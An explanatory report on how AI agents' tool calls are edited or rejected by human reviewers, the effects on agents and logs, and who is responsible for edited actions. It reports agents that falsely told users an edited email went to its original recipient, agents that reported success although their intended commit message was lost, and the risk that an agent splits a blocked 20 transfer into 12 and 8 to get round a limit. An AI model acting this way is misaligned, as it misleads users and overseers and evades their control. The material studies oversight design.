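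lesong36 suggests that the agent compares the user's request with the result and finds the request unfulfilled. That is a sensible reading of a record in which nobody with authority has changed the request. It also suggests why larger edits are riskier, since correcting a spelling mistake leaves the request satisfied and replacing the whole message doesn't. On this explanation, the important measure of an edit is how much of the request it leaves undone. Changing 20 to 12 replaces a single number, but 40% of the bill remains unpaid.

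Telling the agent about the edit helps but may not be enough. A developer who proposed a fix, zhangzhefang-github (2025), reported that some models, such as Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, could repeat the call even after a reminder that the tool had run with edited arguments. In other cases the agent didn't repeat the call but told the user that the email had gone to the original recipient.

The developer then rewrote the reminder, partly in capitals, to say that the task was complete and that the agent must not run the tool again. With this wording, the Llama model made no further attempts, though the tests were informal and the models are old. The stronger wording would be wrong for Ada's payment, because that task is not complete and the agent may later need the transfer tool for the remaining 8.

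A note may also lose its effect during a long task. In *AgentTether*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents doing simulated customer-service work for a shop, an airline and a bank. After a failed attempt, each agent started again with written instructions about what to do differently. Almost every run followed the instructions at first, but only 71% had followed them all through the fifth tool call, and fewer than half through the thirteenth. The instructions often contained several points, and breaking one counted as a failure, so a single sentence about an edited payment might stay effective for longer. Even so, an application could usefully show the note again whenever the agent proposes a call that a reviewer has already replaced.

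### When commands change by accident

Tool calls can also change without an overseer editing them. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines shell commands, the typed instructions coding agents use to operate a computer. A command passes through several layers of software before reaching the program that runs it, and any layer can alter it. For example, `console.log("test")` prints the word "test", but if a layer removes the quotation marks, the program looks for a variable called "test" instead.

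These alterations are faults, not attempts to supervise the agent. But they affect the agent in the same way as a reviewer's edit without a note, because the record shows one command with the result of another. They are therefore good evidence of what happens when nobody records a change.

The main data were 47,828 shell calls from 261 working sessions on Windows, in which six developers at one company used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The researchers replayed the calls, replacing the program that would have executed them with a harmless substitute that reported the text it received. Two commands can look different and mean the same thing, so the researchers used the receiving program's own rules for reading commands to decide whether a difference mattered.

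The calls at risk were mainly those that carried code, escape sequences (special characters written with a backslash) or long text. Claude Code's Bash tool changed 902 of 7,491 such calls, or 12.0%. Across both agents, 1,199 calls changed, or 10.0% of the calls at risk and about 2.5% of all calls in the data.

The result often gave no sign of the change. The most common fault in the Bash tool merged each pair of backslashes into one. Of the calls that ran with this fault, 80.7% performed the wrong action without giving the agent an error message. The tool also cut off very long commands, but those failed with an error.

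The rates don't represent coding agents in general, because Windows caused most of the changes. On Linux, agents that passed the command directly to the shell delivered every call unchanged, including more than 160,000 from one outside set of Codex sessions. But all ten agent programs in the study changed some calls on Windows, Linux or both.

### Who gets the blame for an unrecorded change

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a reader could tell from the record why a call had failed. In their set of 102 failed calls with agreed causes, the path from agent to program had caused 56. A language model that read the whole record of each failure attributed 97 of the 102 to the agent's model and none of the 56 to the path.

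Other ways of questioning the language model did little better. One identified 29 of the 56 path failures but wrongly attributed 20 of the other 46 cases to the path. Checking what the program had received identified 54 of the 56, with one false alarm. The 102 cases were not a representative sample of failures. When the researchers applied the same check to all 426 calls that had failed with a Bash or Python syntax error, it attributed 306 (72%) to the path.

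The agents made similar mistakes about their own work. In one test, 13 models had to save a change to a program with a message that contained quotation marks. All of them wrote a correct command, but the quotation marks were lost on the way. Only one of 39 runs saved the intended message, and in 19 the agent reported success anyway.

An unrecorded edit by a reviewer would probably mislead people in the same way. Someone who finds that Ada's bill is 8 short would see a call for 20 and a successful result, and might conclude that the bank or the agent had made a mistake. Training on such a record would also give the agent's proposal credit for a different action, as described earlier.

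The log therefore needs to include the text the tool received, as well as the proposal and the edit, because the reviewer's decision doesn't reliably show what ran. In LangChain, for example, developers can write a rule for which calls need review, and the application checks the rule again after the reviewer answers. If the rule no longer applies, the application ignores the reviewer's answer, even a rejection, and runs the tool.

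Yang and colleagues also tried including both the command the agent sent and the command the tool received in the tool's result. This didn't significantly improve the scores of the two models for which they report the test. The result is weak evidence about notes on deliberate edits, though, because the same fault would also damage the agent's next command. But an agent that learns of a reviewer's edit can usually act on the information.

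Repairing the path worked much better. The researchers built a tool that delivers each command in a form the faulty layer can't alter, and refuses any command it can't deliver as written. Replaying the agents' recorded actions over the repaired path fixed 137 of 173 test failures that involved a changed command. The tool's refusals follow the principle that it is better to stop a command and report it than to run a different one without notice.

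### Rejecting the call and explaining why

A reviewer who objects to the payment to Ada could also reject it with an explanation, such as "Transfers above 12 need approval from finance." The agent can then propose a transfer of 12, ask the user to contact finance, or leave the bill unpaid until approval arrives. A reviewer who edits the amount to 12 makes that decision for the agent, perhaps without noticing the other options.

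Rejecting a call also avoids the need to divide credit in training, since the agent wrote whatever call finally runs. But it requires another step by the agent and another review. The agent may also satisfy the explanation for the rejection without respecting its purpose, for example by proposing one transfer of 12 and another of 8.

*StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that agents can use such explanations. Before a coding agent's call runs, a program checks it for references to things that don't exist, such as a missing file or a misspelt function. The program blocks a faulty call and tells the agent exactly what is wrong, and the agent writes a replacement.

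In a controlled test with 100 faulty calls, 25 from each of four coding agents, the replacement fixed the problem in 95 cases. In 88 of those, it introduced no new problem of the same kind. In four of the five failures, the replacement swapped the missing name for a similar one that didn't exist either. In a live test, the agent's first replacement cleared the problem and ran successfully in 45 of 46 cases.

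Repairing the calls didn't lead to more finished tasks. Shan and colleagues continued 79 runs from the point where the program had found a faulty call, once with blocking and once without. The agent solved 48 of the 79 tasks either way, but blocking reduced its working time by 15.8% and the amount of text it processed by 11.8%. When a faulty call runs, the agent usually gets an error message and can recover, so the early warning mostly saved it extra steps.

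These faults are also unusually easy to explain, because they are matters of fact, such as whether a file exists. A reviewer's objection to the tone of an email gives the agent much less information. *AgentTether* suggests that the detail in an explanation matters a great deal. Its agents got up to three more attempts at 123 tasks they had failed the first time. They solved 53 with no feedback, 48 with only an assessment of the failed outcome, and 74 with a diagnosis of the decision that had gone wrong. This feedback came between attempts rather than during them, but a bare "rejected" probably has the same weakness as feedback on the outcome alone.

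### Whether a correction repairs the decision

An edit or a rejection can move an agent away from a wrong choice without leading it to the right one. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, measured how often this happens when a model can call a tool, ask the user for more information, answer directly, or decline. They changed the model's internal activity while it was deciding, not the arguments of its calls.

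Suppose a model calls a flight-search tool too readily, and the intervention makes it ask for more information instead. If the user forgot to name a departure city, the question is correct. If none of the tools can do what the user wants, the model should have declined, so asking is also a mistake. If the user gave all the details, the original call was right, and the intervention replaced it with an unnecessary question.

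With a small model called Phi-3.5-mini, the intervention acted on 200 wrong decisions and 93 correct ones:

| Decision before | Result | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Became correct | 107 |
| Wrong | Became wrong in a different way | 46 |
| Wrong | Stayed the same | 47 |
| Correct | Stayed correct | 41 |
| Correct | Became wrong | 52 |

The model changed 153 of its 200 wrong choices, but only 107 became correct. The intervention also spoiled 52 correct decisions, more than half of those it touched, leaving a net improvement of 55. With Qwen3-8B, by contrast, 38 of the 52 wrong choices that changed became correct and no correct decision was lost, though the intervention touched only six correct decisions.

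A human reviewer who reads the call should do better than an automatic adjustment to a network, but the same counts would still be useful for assessing reviewers. An application that records only how many bad calls reviewers changed will miss the new mistakes they made and the good calls they spoiled.

Frequent corrections can cause problems. One version of *AgentTether* added warnings as the agent worked, for example when it repeated a call or was about to change an account too early. Among the 83 banking tasks that the agent had failed at first, it solved 13 with the warnings that it hadn't solved with the diagnosis alone, but failed 3 that it had. It received an average of 11.3 warnings on each of those 13 tasks and 29.3 on each of the 3. Zhao and colleagues found that when warnings kept appearing around an action that the task required, the agent could keep revising its plan and never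 take the action.

Three tasks are too few to show that the number of warnings was the cause, and an agent already in difficulty also sets off more warnings. But the pattern is a reason for reviewers to worry about correcting the same call repeatedly. After a second correction, it may be better to explain the whole problem or take over.

### Choosing between an edit and a rejection

None of these studies compares editing a call with rejecting it and explaining why, using the same calls in a live agent. Shan and colleagues compared rejection with letting faulty calls run. The reports of repeated emails concern edits, but they come from individual users and have no comparison group. Whether editing or rejecting leaves more tasks intact has therefore not been measured.

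Until there is one, the choice depends on what the reviewer knows. An edit makes sense if the reviewer knows the right value and the change leaves the user's request satisfied, as when the agent has mistyped an account number. A rejection would only cause delay, because the agent has nothing left to reconsider. If the change leaves part of the request undone, as with Ada's 8, or affects later steps, a rejection with a specific reason lets the agent revise the rest of its plan. A rejection is also safer when the reviewer might be wrong, because the agent can object before anything runs.

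In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could collect tool calls that reviewers want to change and randomly assign each one to an edit with a note, an edit without one, or a rejection with a reason. They would then count repeated calls, finished tasks and false reports to the user, and measure how long reviewers spent. Reviewers' time matters because a rejection that produces a better plan may still be impractical if every payment needs two reviews.

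## Who is responsible for an edited action

A complete log of an edited payment shows which part the agent chose and which part the reviewer changed. It doesn't settle who should answer for a loss, partly because "responsible" can mean several things. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, distinguish four:

- Causal responsibility is how much someone's choices contributed to the outcome.
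- Role responsibility is a duty that comes with someone's job, such as checking payments before they go out.
- Legal responsibility, or liability, is what a court can punish someone for or make them pay for.
- Moral responsibility is whether someone deserves blame.

The duty to catch a mistake, the blame for missing it and the obligation to compensate for it often don't fall on the same party. A reviewer whose job is to check 2,000 payments a day has a duty to catch every mistake but little chance of doing so, and hardly deserves blame for missing one. The employer may still have to compensate whoever lost money.

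### Three ways an edited payment can go wrong

When a reviewer cuts the payment to Ada from 20 to 12 and releases it, a mistake may be in the part the reviewer left unchanged, in the edit, or only in the combination of the two.

| Mistake | What the agent proposed | Why the reviewer changed it to 12 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left in | 20 to Ada, but the invoice is from Bob, for 12 | To match the invoice | Ada receives Bob's money |
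| Introduced | 20 to Ada, which is correct | Misread the invoice | Ada receives 8 too little |
| Combined | 20 to Ada, labelled "paid in full" | To pay a first instalment | The accounts program closes Ada's invoice with 8 unpaid |

In the combined case, neither choice is wrong on its own. A payment of 20 would have settled the invoice, and an instalment of 12 without the label would have left it open.

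### The case for holding the editor responsible

The reviewer saw the payment and released it when they could have stopped it. Making the reviewer answer for the whole payment makes it clear who is responsible before anything goes wrong and gives them a reason to read every field. Aviation has long had such a rule. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) quotes the American regulation, which makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for, and … the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft, however much of the flight the autopilot controls.

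A formal argument also supports this view. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) counts people as responsible for an outcome if they had a choice that would have prevented it whatever the others did. For example, a dance team of a woman and two men can compete only if the woman wears the same colour as at least one of the men. If all three choose their colours separately and she matches neither man, nobody is responsible, because none of them could have guaranteed a match. If the woman chooses last, having seen what the men are wearing, she can always match one of them, so she alone is responsible if the team fails. An editor who sees the whole proposal and can change any part of it is in the same position as the woman who chooses last.

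A reviewer who changes one field and releases the payment is at fault for a wrong name in another field if the name was on the screen and checking it was part of the job. Changing one field doesn't necessarily endorse the others, since the reviewer may never have read them, but the fault doesn't depend on endorsement. A reviewer who had approved the payment unchanged would be just as much at fault, so the edit adds little to the reviewer's responsibility for the name.

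The view has to change when the editor is a safety filter or a copilot, because software, including the agent itself, can't deserve blame or pay damages. Jiang and Naumov suggest that, for now, responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers.

### Dividing responsibility by contribution

A rival view is that each side should answer for what it contributed. The agent's owner would then pay for the wrong name, and the reviewer or their employer would pay for the misread invoice. Some courts already divide damages this way under comparative responsibility, where each party pays in proportion to its contribution. Douer and Meyer (2023) explain in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* that the general rule in civil cases is instead all or nothing, so a cause that is slightly more likely than not counts as certain.

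The ResQu model is an attempt to measure that contribution. It defines the human's share as

share = H(executed action, given the agent's output) / H(executed action)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The top line is the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew everything the agent had observed, calculated and proposed. In the model, only the human can be the source of that uncertainty.

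Suppose the agent proposes 12 for half its payments and 20 for the other half. If the reviewer approves everything, the agent's output fully determines the payments and the reviewer's share is 0. If the reviewer switches one payment in ten to the other amount, the reviewer's share rises to 47% when those switches can't be predicted from the agent's output, even though they are rare.

The model gives a reviewer no share of responsibility for predictable edits. If the agent proposes either 8 or 20 and the reviewer always cuts 20 to 12, the proposal determines the payment, so the reviewer's share is 0% even if half the payments change. This makes some sense, because whoever set the limit made the decision. But a reviewer who chose between two amounts by tossing a coin would have a share of 100%, so the model measures influence, not care or good judgement.

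Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the final decision to a person. They assume the person is rational and knows how accurate the system is. When the system is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from non-targets, the person's share of responsibility falls below 20%. When it is more than three times as good, the share is close to 0. When the two are equally good, the share is between 40% and 60% if both are accurate and between 60% and 80% if both are poor. The share also rises when the person and the designers disagree strongly about which mistakes are worse, because the person then relies less on the system.

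In this example the person can override every classification, so a low share comes from sensibly relying on a better classifier, not from a lack of authority. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, because it may make someone answerable for outcomes they hardly influence.

The share is an average over many decisions. It assumes that neither the person nor the system changes over time, and doesn't account for how long the person has to decide. It could help an employer assess a reviewing job, but it can't show who is responsible for one payment to Ada.

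### Whether another choice would have avoided the loss

Counterfactual attribution does apply to a single event. It asks whether another choice by a given party would have avoided the outcome. Under Jiang and Naumov's strict test, that choice must have worked whatever the others did, so the answer depends on what the application lets the reviewer do. (The first row assumes that the reviewer can't set the amount to zero.)

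| What the reviewer can do | Mistake left in | Mistake introduced | Combined mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change the amount only | Agent | Reviewer | Both |
| Change the amount or reject | Both | Reviewer | Both |
| Change any field or reject | Reviewer | Reviewer | Reviewer |

When the reviewer can change only the amount, the answers match most people's intuitions. Only the agent could have kept Ada's name off Bob's payment, and only the reviewer could have ensured the right amount. In the combined case, both are fully responsible, because the agent could have prevented the loss by omitting the label and the reviewer could have prevented it by leaving the amount at 20. Jiang and Naumov give the example of two factories that kill the fish in a river only if both pollute it, and warn that each can then blame the other.

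The agent is never responsible once the reviewer can change every field, because a correct proposal would not have guaranteed a correct payment. Even if the agent had named Bob, the reviewer could have changed the name to Ada. This is a strange reason to excuse the agent when the reviewer did not change the name.

The strict test can also leave nobody responsible. Suppose the reviewer can only change the amount or reject the payment, and the loss is that Bob went unpaid. The agent could have named Bob, but the reviewer might then have rejected the payment. The reviewer couldn't have paid Bob, because the proposal named Ada. So neither is responsible for Bob going unpaid, though both are fully responsible for Ada receiving the money. Jiang and Naumov describe a similar case in which a prisoner escapes execution only if both a clemency board and the governor agree. If both refuse, neither could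 have saved the prisoner alone.

A looser test is to consider what would have happened if one party had chosen differently and the others had behaved as they did. If the agent had named Bob, this reviewer would have left Bob's name alone too, so the agent is again responsible for the wrong name, and so is the reviewer, who could have corrected it. The reviewer alone is responsible for misreading the invoice, and both are responsible for the combined mistake. These answers are more sensible, but they still make both parties fully responsible in two of the three cases and provide no way to divide the bill.

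### Splitting a tie

Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, divide responsibility with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. Write P(group) for the chance of the loss if the members of that group behave as they did and everyone else does their best to prevent it. With two parties,

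agent's share = ½ × [P(agent) − P(nobody)] + ½ × [P(both) − P(reviewer)]

and the reviewer's share is the same with the two names exchanged. For the combined mistake, P(both) is 1 and the other three are 0, because either party could have prevented the loss. Each gets a share of 0.5. For the misread invoice, the reviewer gets 1 and the agent 0.

The method is more informative when prevention might have failed. Suppose Ada's name was wrong because the agent didn't look up the invoice and the reviewer didn't check the name. If the agent had looked it up, it would still have got the name wrong 10% of the time. If the reviewer had checked, they would have missed a wrong name half the time. Then:

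- P(both) = 1
- P(agent) = 0.5
- P(reviewer) = 0.1
- P(nobody) = 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05

The agent's share is ½ × 0.45 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.675, and the reviewer's is ½ × 0.05 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.275. They add up to 0.95 because the remaining 0.05 was unavoidable. The agent's share is larger because it had the better chance of preventing the mistake. In Mu and Najib's example, two cars collide at a snowy junction after neither brakes. The car that would have stopped 80% of the time gets a share of 0.64, and the one that would have stopped 40% gets 0.24.

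In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) object that the Shapley value can put more blame on whoever contributes more to a task. A reviewer who becomes better at spotting wrong names would get a larger share of the blame for a day when they didn't look, which may be fair but penalizes them for improving.

### The case for holding the designer or deployer responsible

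All these calculations take the reviewer's options as given, but a developer decides which permissions the reviewer has. Granting a single permission can move responsibility for the wrong name from the agent to the reviewer.

Designers also choose what the reviewer sees. If a clearer screen meant that a careful reviewer missed 10% of wrong names instead of 50%, the reviewer's share of responsibility would rise from 0.275 to 0.495. It is fairer to hold the editor responsible when the design is good, and poor design is a reason to hold the designer or the deployer (the organisation that put the system to use) responsible instead.

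The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 supports this view. After a fault, automatic safety systems started extra pumps to cool the reactor. The operators thought there was too much water and switched the remaining pumps off, which made the accident much worse. But Elish points out that the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout, so what they saw on the display gave them a reason for their error.

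A designer may also remove an editor. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car, a modified Volvo, killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The Volvo's own automatic braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving. According to the reporting Elish cites, that braking system would probably have stopped the car in time.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin include the designer in a formal rule for assigning responsibility. They simulated a clinic in which an AI diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays and referred uncertain cases to a doctor, who was simulated by a more accurate program. The clinic made 158 errors. Under the rule, the doctor is responsible only for the two errors in cases the doctor reviewed. The AI and whoever designed the method for deciding which cases to refer share responsibility for the other 156.

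The doctor would have diagnosed 73 of those 156 correctly, so asking for help would have avoided those errors. But the doctor would have got the other 83 wrong too, so the counterfactual test doesn't justify holding the designer responsible for them. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin do so because they think an AI should always consider whether a human could help. That is role responsibility, and it could apply equally to a payment screen that fails to draw attention to a doubtful name.

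### The responsibility gap

Designers can reply that they could not fully control or predict what a learning machine would do, and Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, generalises this reply. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts. The operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for what it does when it works as the manual specifies, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. Neither rule suits a machine that keeps learning, because its behaviour depends on experience that nobody chose or can fully inspect.

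Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting is expensive. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, and nobody was operating the lift. If it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible, there is a responsibility gap.

An edited payment can produce a similar gap. The developer couldn't have predicted that the agent would choose Ada. The reviewer's screen showed only the amount, and the employer followed the instructions. Each of them lacked either control or knowledge.

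Matthias briefly considers having a human expert verify a machine's output and take responsibility for it. He rejects the idea for a cancer-diagnosis machine because the machine is meant for places that have no expert. That reason doesn't apply to edited actions, which by definition have an overseer. His other reasons for doubting supervision may still apply, since the machine may know more than its supervisor or act too fast to follow. The responsibility gap is therefore narrower for edited actions than for unsupervised ones. There is no gap when an attentive reviewer misreads a clear invoice. A gap is most plausible when the mistake is in a part of the action that the editor had no way to assess.

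A victim can still be compensated when no one is to blame. Matthias notes that societies already use insurance and taxes to spread the cost of accidents that were nobody's fault.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish argues that people tend to fill such gaps by blaming the nearest human. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person takes the blame for a failure, even if they had little control over the technology, and this protects the technology's reputation.

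One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The aircraft's computers normally overrode any pilot command that would cause a stall, which amounts to a safety filter. When ice blocked the speed sensors, that protection switched off. One pilot then pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and the crew never recovered. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbus aircraft. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes.

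Some agents in the quadrotor experiments had a similar problem: after training with a filter, they could barely fly without one. Whoever designs a filter that may switch itself off is partly responsible for preparing the human pilot to fly without it.

The person operating a machine doesn't always get the blame when it fails. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while its display showed the technicians that it had delivered no dose. Press reports blamed the computer, and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer. Elish suggests this was because the technicians had no way of knowing about the fault, and because the accidents became public only after investigators had traced the fault to the software.

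An editor is more exposed than those technicians, because an approval log puts the editor's name next to the final version of the action. Elish's evidence is a small number of famous accidents, though, and it concerns public opinion more than legal liability. (Blame experiments and a court case against Tesla provide more direct evidence.)

### When the editor had little time or saw only part of the action

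Matthias gives the example of a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute radio delay. If the vehicle falls into a hole, the technician isn't responsible, even though they gave the commands. An editor who has three seconds to decide, or whose screen shows only one field, has a milder form of the same excuse.

Douer and Meyer (2023) propose two measures that take this excuse into account for a single event. The first measures the share of the information behind a decision that came from the person. It compares what the person should have concluded from all the evidence with what they would have concluded from only the machine's evidence or only their own. If a reviewer saw only a summary written by the agent, their share is 0.

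The other measure is how reasonable the person's action was, given what they knew at the time:

score = exp(expected value of the action taken − expected value of the best action)

Suppose looking up an invoice costs 2 in staff time and paying the wrong person costs 100. If names are wrong 1% of the time, releasing a payment without looking has an expected cost of 1, so it is the best choice and scores 1. If the screen warns that another supplier has a similar name, and the risk is 5%, the expected cost of releasing the payment is 5. That is 3 more than the cost of looking up the invoice, so the score is exp(−3), or about 0.05.

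The exact score means little because it depends on the unit used for costs. If the reviewer's employer counts the same costs in tens, the score rises from 0.05 to 0.74. But the comparison behind the score is the right way to judge the reviewer, because it uses the evidence available before the payment rather than the outcome.

Time pressure is a weaker excuse when the editor can reject an action they haven't had time to check. This is usually possible with a payment, which can wait, but not with a moving car. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, studied 24 people in a driving simulator whose automatic steering sometimes headed for a motorcyclist without warning. In one mode, the driver and the automation turned the wheel together, so the driver was continuously editing the car's steering. In the other, the driver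 could take full control by pushing the wheel firmly enough. Participants felt less in control when the wheel resisted them or the car seemed to have different intentions.

Drivers of such cars remain legally responsible, although they do less of the driving. George and colleagues favour designing systems for "meaningful human control", which requires, among other things, that responsibility for the system's behaviour be traceable to at least one person. An editor can reasonably be that person only if the design gives them enough time, information and authority to act. Otherwise, responsibility should be traced to whoever set the time limit or designed the screen.

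### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act concerns human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. An agent that only pays suppliers would probably not count as high-risk, but one that helps decide who gets a loan could.

*Article 14*, as posted by the European Commission, requires the provider to enable overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. Overseers must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output, and to intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely.

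The article doesn't mention partial edits. Changing one field of a proposed decision fits the ordinary meaning of "override" or "intervene", but the wording doesn't clearly require a system to let the overseer edit a decision as well as refuse it. The article also doesn't specify who is liable when an edited output causes harm. Its requirements are still relevant to whether the editor has an excuse, because a provider who hid an important field would find it hard to argue that the overseer could interpret the output properly.

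For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. Either person could prevent a wrongful arrest by refusing to confirm the match, so both would be fully responsible for the arrest under Jiang and Naumov's test.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control them. A bank that gave an untrained reviewer a few seconds per loan would have trouble showing that it had met the oversight duty. Article 26 doesn't specify that the logs must distinguish the system's proposal from the reviewer's edit, though an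 investigator would need that information most.

These rules don't apply yet. The privacy think tank FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that an amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, adding a human reviewer doesn't stop a system from counting as high-risk. In December 2025, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), noted that a European technical standard on logging, transparency and human oversight was still under development. A requirement to record the proposal and the edit separately would fit well in that standard.

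## How observers and a jury have divided the blame

Elish's claim that people blame the nearest human rests on a few famous accidents. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, tested a similar idea by asking US residents to judge invented crashes. In most of the stories, the car has a primary driver, who drives, and a secondary driver, who watches and is supposed to step in if the primary driver makes a mistake. Either can be a person or a machine. When the primary driver is a machine, the car is like a Tesla on Autopilot, which steers and sets the speed while a person supervises. When the secondary driver is a machine, it is like a Toyota system that takes over from a human driver in an emergency.

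Each participant read two stories, both ending in a pedestrian's death:

- Missed intervention: the primary driver stays on course towards a pedestrian, and the secondary driver doesn't swerve.
- Bad intervention: the primary driver's course is safe, but the secondary driver swerves into another lane and hits a pedestrian there.

A missed intervention is like a reviewer leaving a mistake in, and a bad intervention is like a reviewer introducing one. The comparison is loose because the swerve completely replaces the primary driver's steering, so it is closer to a takeover than to a partial edit. None of the stories involves two choices that are harmless separately but fatal together.

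Participants rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death. They answered the two questions similarly, so the researchers pooled the ratings. The first study had 786 participants and compared all four pairings of human and machine. The second had 779 and compared the mixed pairings with cars that had only one driver. The table shows average ratings from the second study, in which some participants rated the car and others rated its manufacturer.

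| Who drives | Missed: car or maker | Missed: human | Bad: car or maker | Bad: human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human alone | 36.3 | 75.7 | 17.6 | 84.5 |
| Human, with a machine watching | 48.5 | 72.8 | 78.2 | 24.0 |
| Machine, with a human watching | 59.5 | 70.2 | 22.1 | 83.1 |
| Machine alone | 75.6 | 32.6 | 80.6 | 29.6 |

After a missed intervention, participants rated the machine's blame at 75.6 when it drove alone, 59.5 when a human was supposed to be watching it, and 48.5 when it was watching a human.

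Participants rated the human about the same for sharing the car (70.2 to 72.8) as for driving alone (75.7). In the first study, they likewise rated a human between 73 and 78 whether the other driver was a person or a machine. This qualifies the idea of a moral crumple zone, because participants blamed the machine only lightly but didn't blame the person more to make up for it.

People blamed humans and machines about equally for a bad intervention. Blame ratings for the driver who swerved ranged from 78 to 87 across the two studies, with no significant difference between humans and machines. If the same holds for edits, people would blame a safety filter that ruins a good command about as much as a human reviewer who does the same.

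Awad and colleagues don't know why the machine gets less blame when both drivers err. Participants considered the human and the machine equally competent, so low expectations of the machine don't explain it. The effect disappeared in a third study, with 973 people, in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. It may therefore depend on an obvious mistake, and many edits, such as softening the tone of an email, aren't so clearly right or wrong.

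Awad and colleagues predict that if juries share this tendency, they will be too lenient with manufacturers when a driver and a car both make mistakes, and lawsuits won't push manufacturers hard enough to improve their designs. The researchers suggest that national safety rules may have to provide that pressure instead.

### Shared blame in an office

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found a similar pattern in stories about bank loans. Across four studies, 1,801 participants each read about a two-member team that processes loan applications. One member is a person, and the other is either an AI system or a second person. An internal investigation finds that the team has made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay, but participants don't learn which member was at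 fault.

Participants divided responsibility on a slider from 0 (all the teammate's) to 100 (all the human employee's). In some studies they imagined being that employee, and in others they judged a stranger.

The employee's share was higher with an AI teammate in every comparison, by 7 to about 14 points. For a filing error that only made extra work for another team, it was 65.0 with an AI and 53.8 with a colleague. The difference was similar for more serious mistakes. People judging themselves also took more responsibility when working with an AI. In the first study they took 47.8% with an AI and 40.8% with a colleague, so they still put slightly more than half on the AI.

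The proposed explanation is that an AI seems less free to choose what it does. In the second study, differences in perceived autonomy accounted for about 5 of the 12 points separating the two kinds of team, so most of the effect has some other cause. Nyilasy and colleagues tested two candidates, a threat to the employee's self-worth and beliefs about whether the AI has a mind, and neither explained it.

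On a single slider, taking responsibility away from the AI automatically gives it to the human. The slider therefore can't show that an AI teammate makes people hold the human more responsible, as the name "AI-induced human responsibility" suggests. When Awad and colleagues asked about each driver separately, only the machine's rating changed much. Both papers may have found the same reluctance to blame a machine that works with a person.

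### What invented accidents leave out

Participants in these experiments read a short story, accepted its facts and answered alone, with nothing at stake. A jury hears witnesses who disagree, follows a judge's instructions and has to reach a decision together. The stories also omit much of what could excuse an editor or count against a designer, such as how long the person had to react and what the manufacturer had promised. The bank studies are also weaker because the researchers didn't preregister them, though they did publish their data.

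Neither paper describes an overseer who changes one part of an action and lets the rest go ahead. In the third bank study, the team could accept a loan amount or change it, but participants weren't told who had changed what. There seems to be no published experiment on how people assign blame after a real edit. The closest evidence is a lawsuit over a car crash.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

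On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot kept the car in its lane and controlled its speed, up to a limit of 45 miles per hour on a road like this one. McGee pressed the accelerator and took the car up to 62. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

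A pretrial ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), confirms that McGee overrode only part of what Autopilot was doing. While he pushed the pedal, "the car continued to steer", as Tesla had designed it to. In the notation used for other edits,

a = (45 mph, keep to the lane)

a' = (62 mph, keep to the lane)

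McGee took over the speed and left the steering to the car. His edit removed a limit, whereas a safety filter's edit enforces one. He wasn't looking at the road, so he left the steering alone without judging whether it was right.

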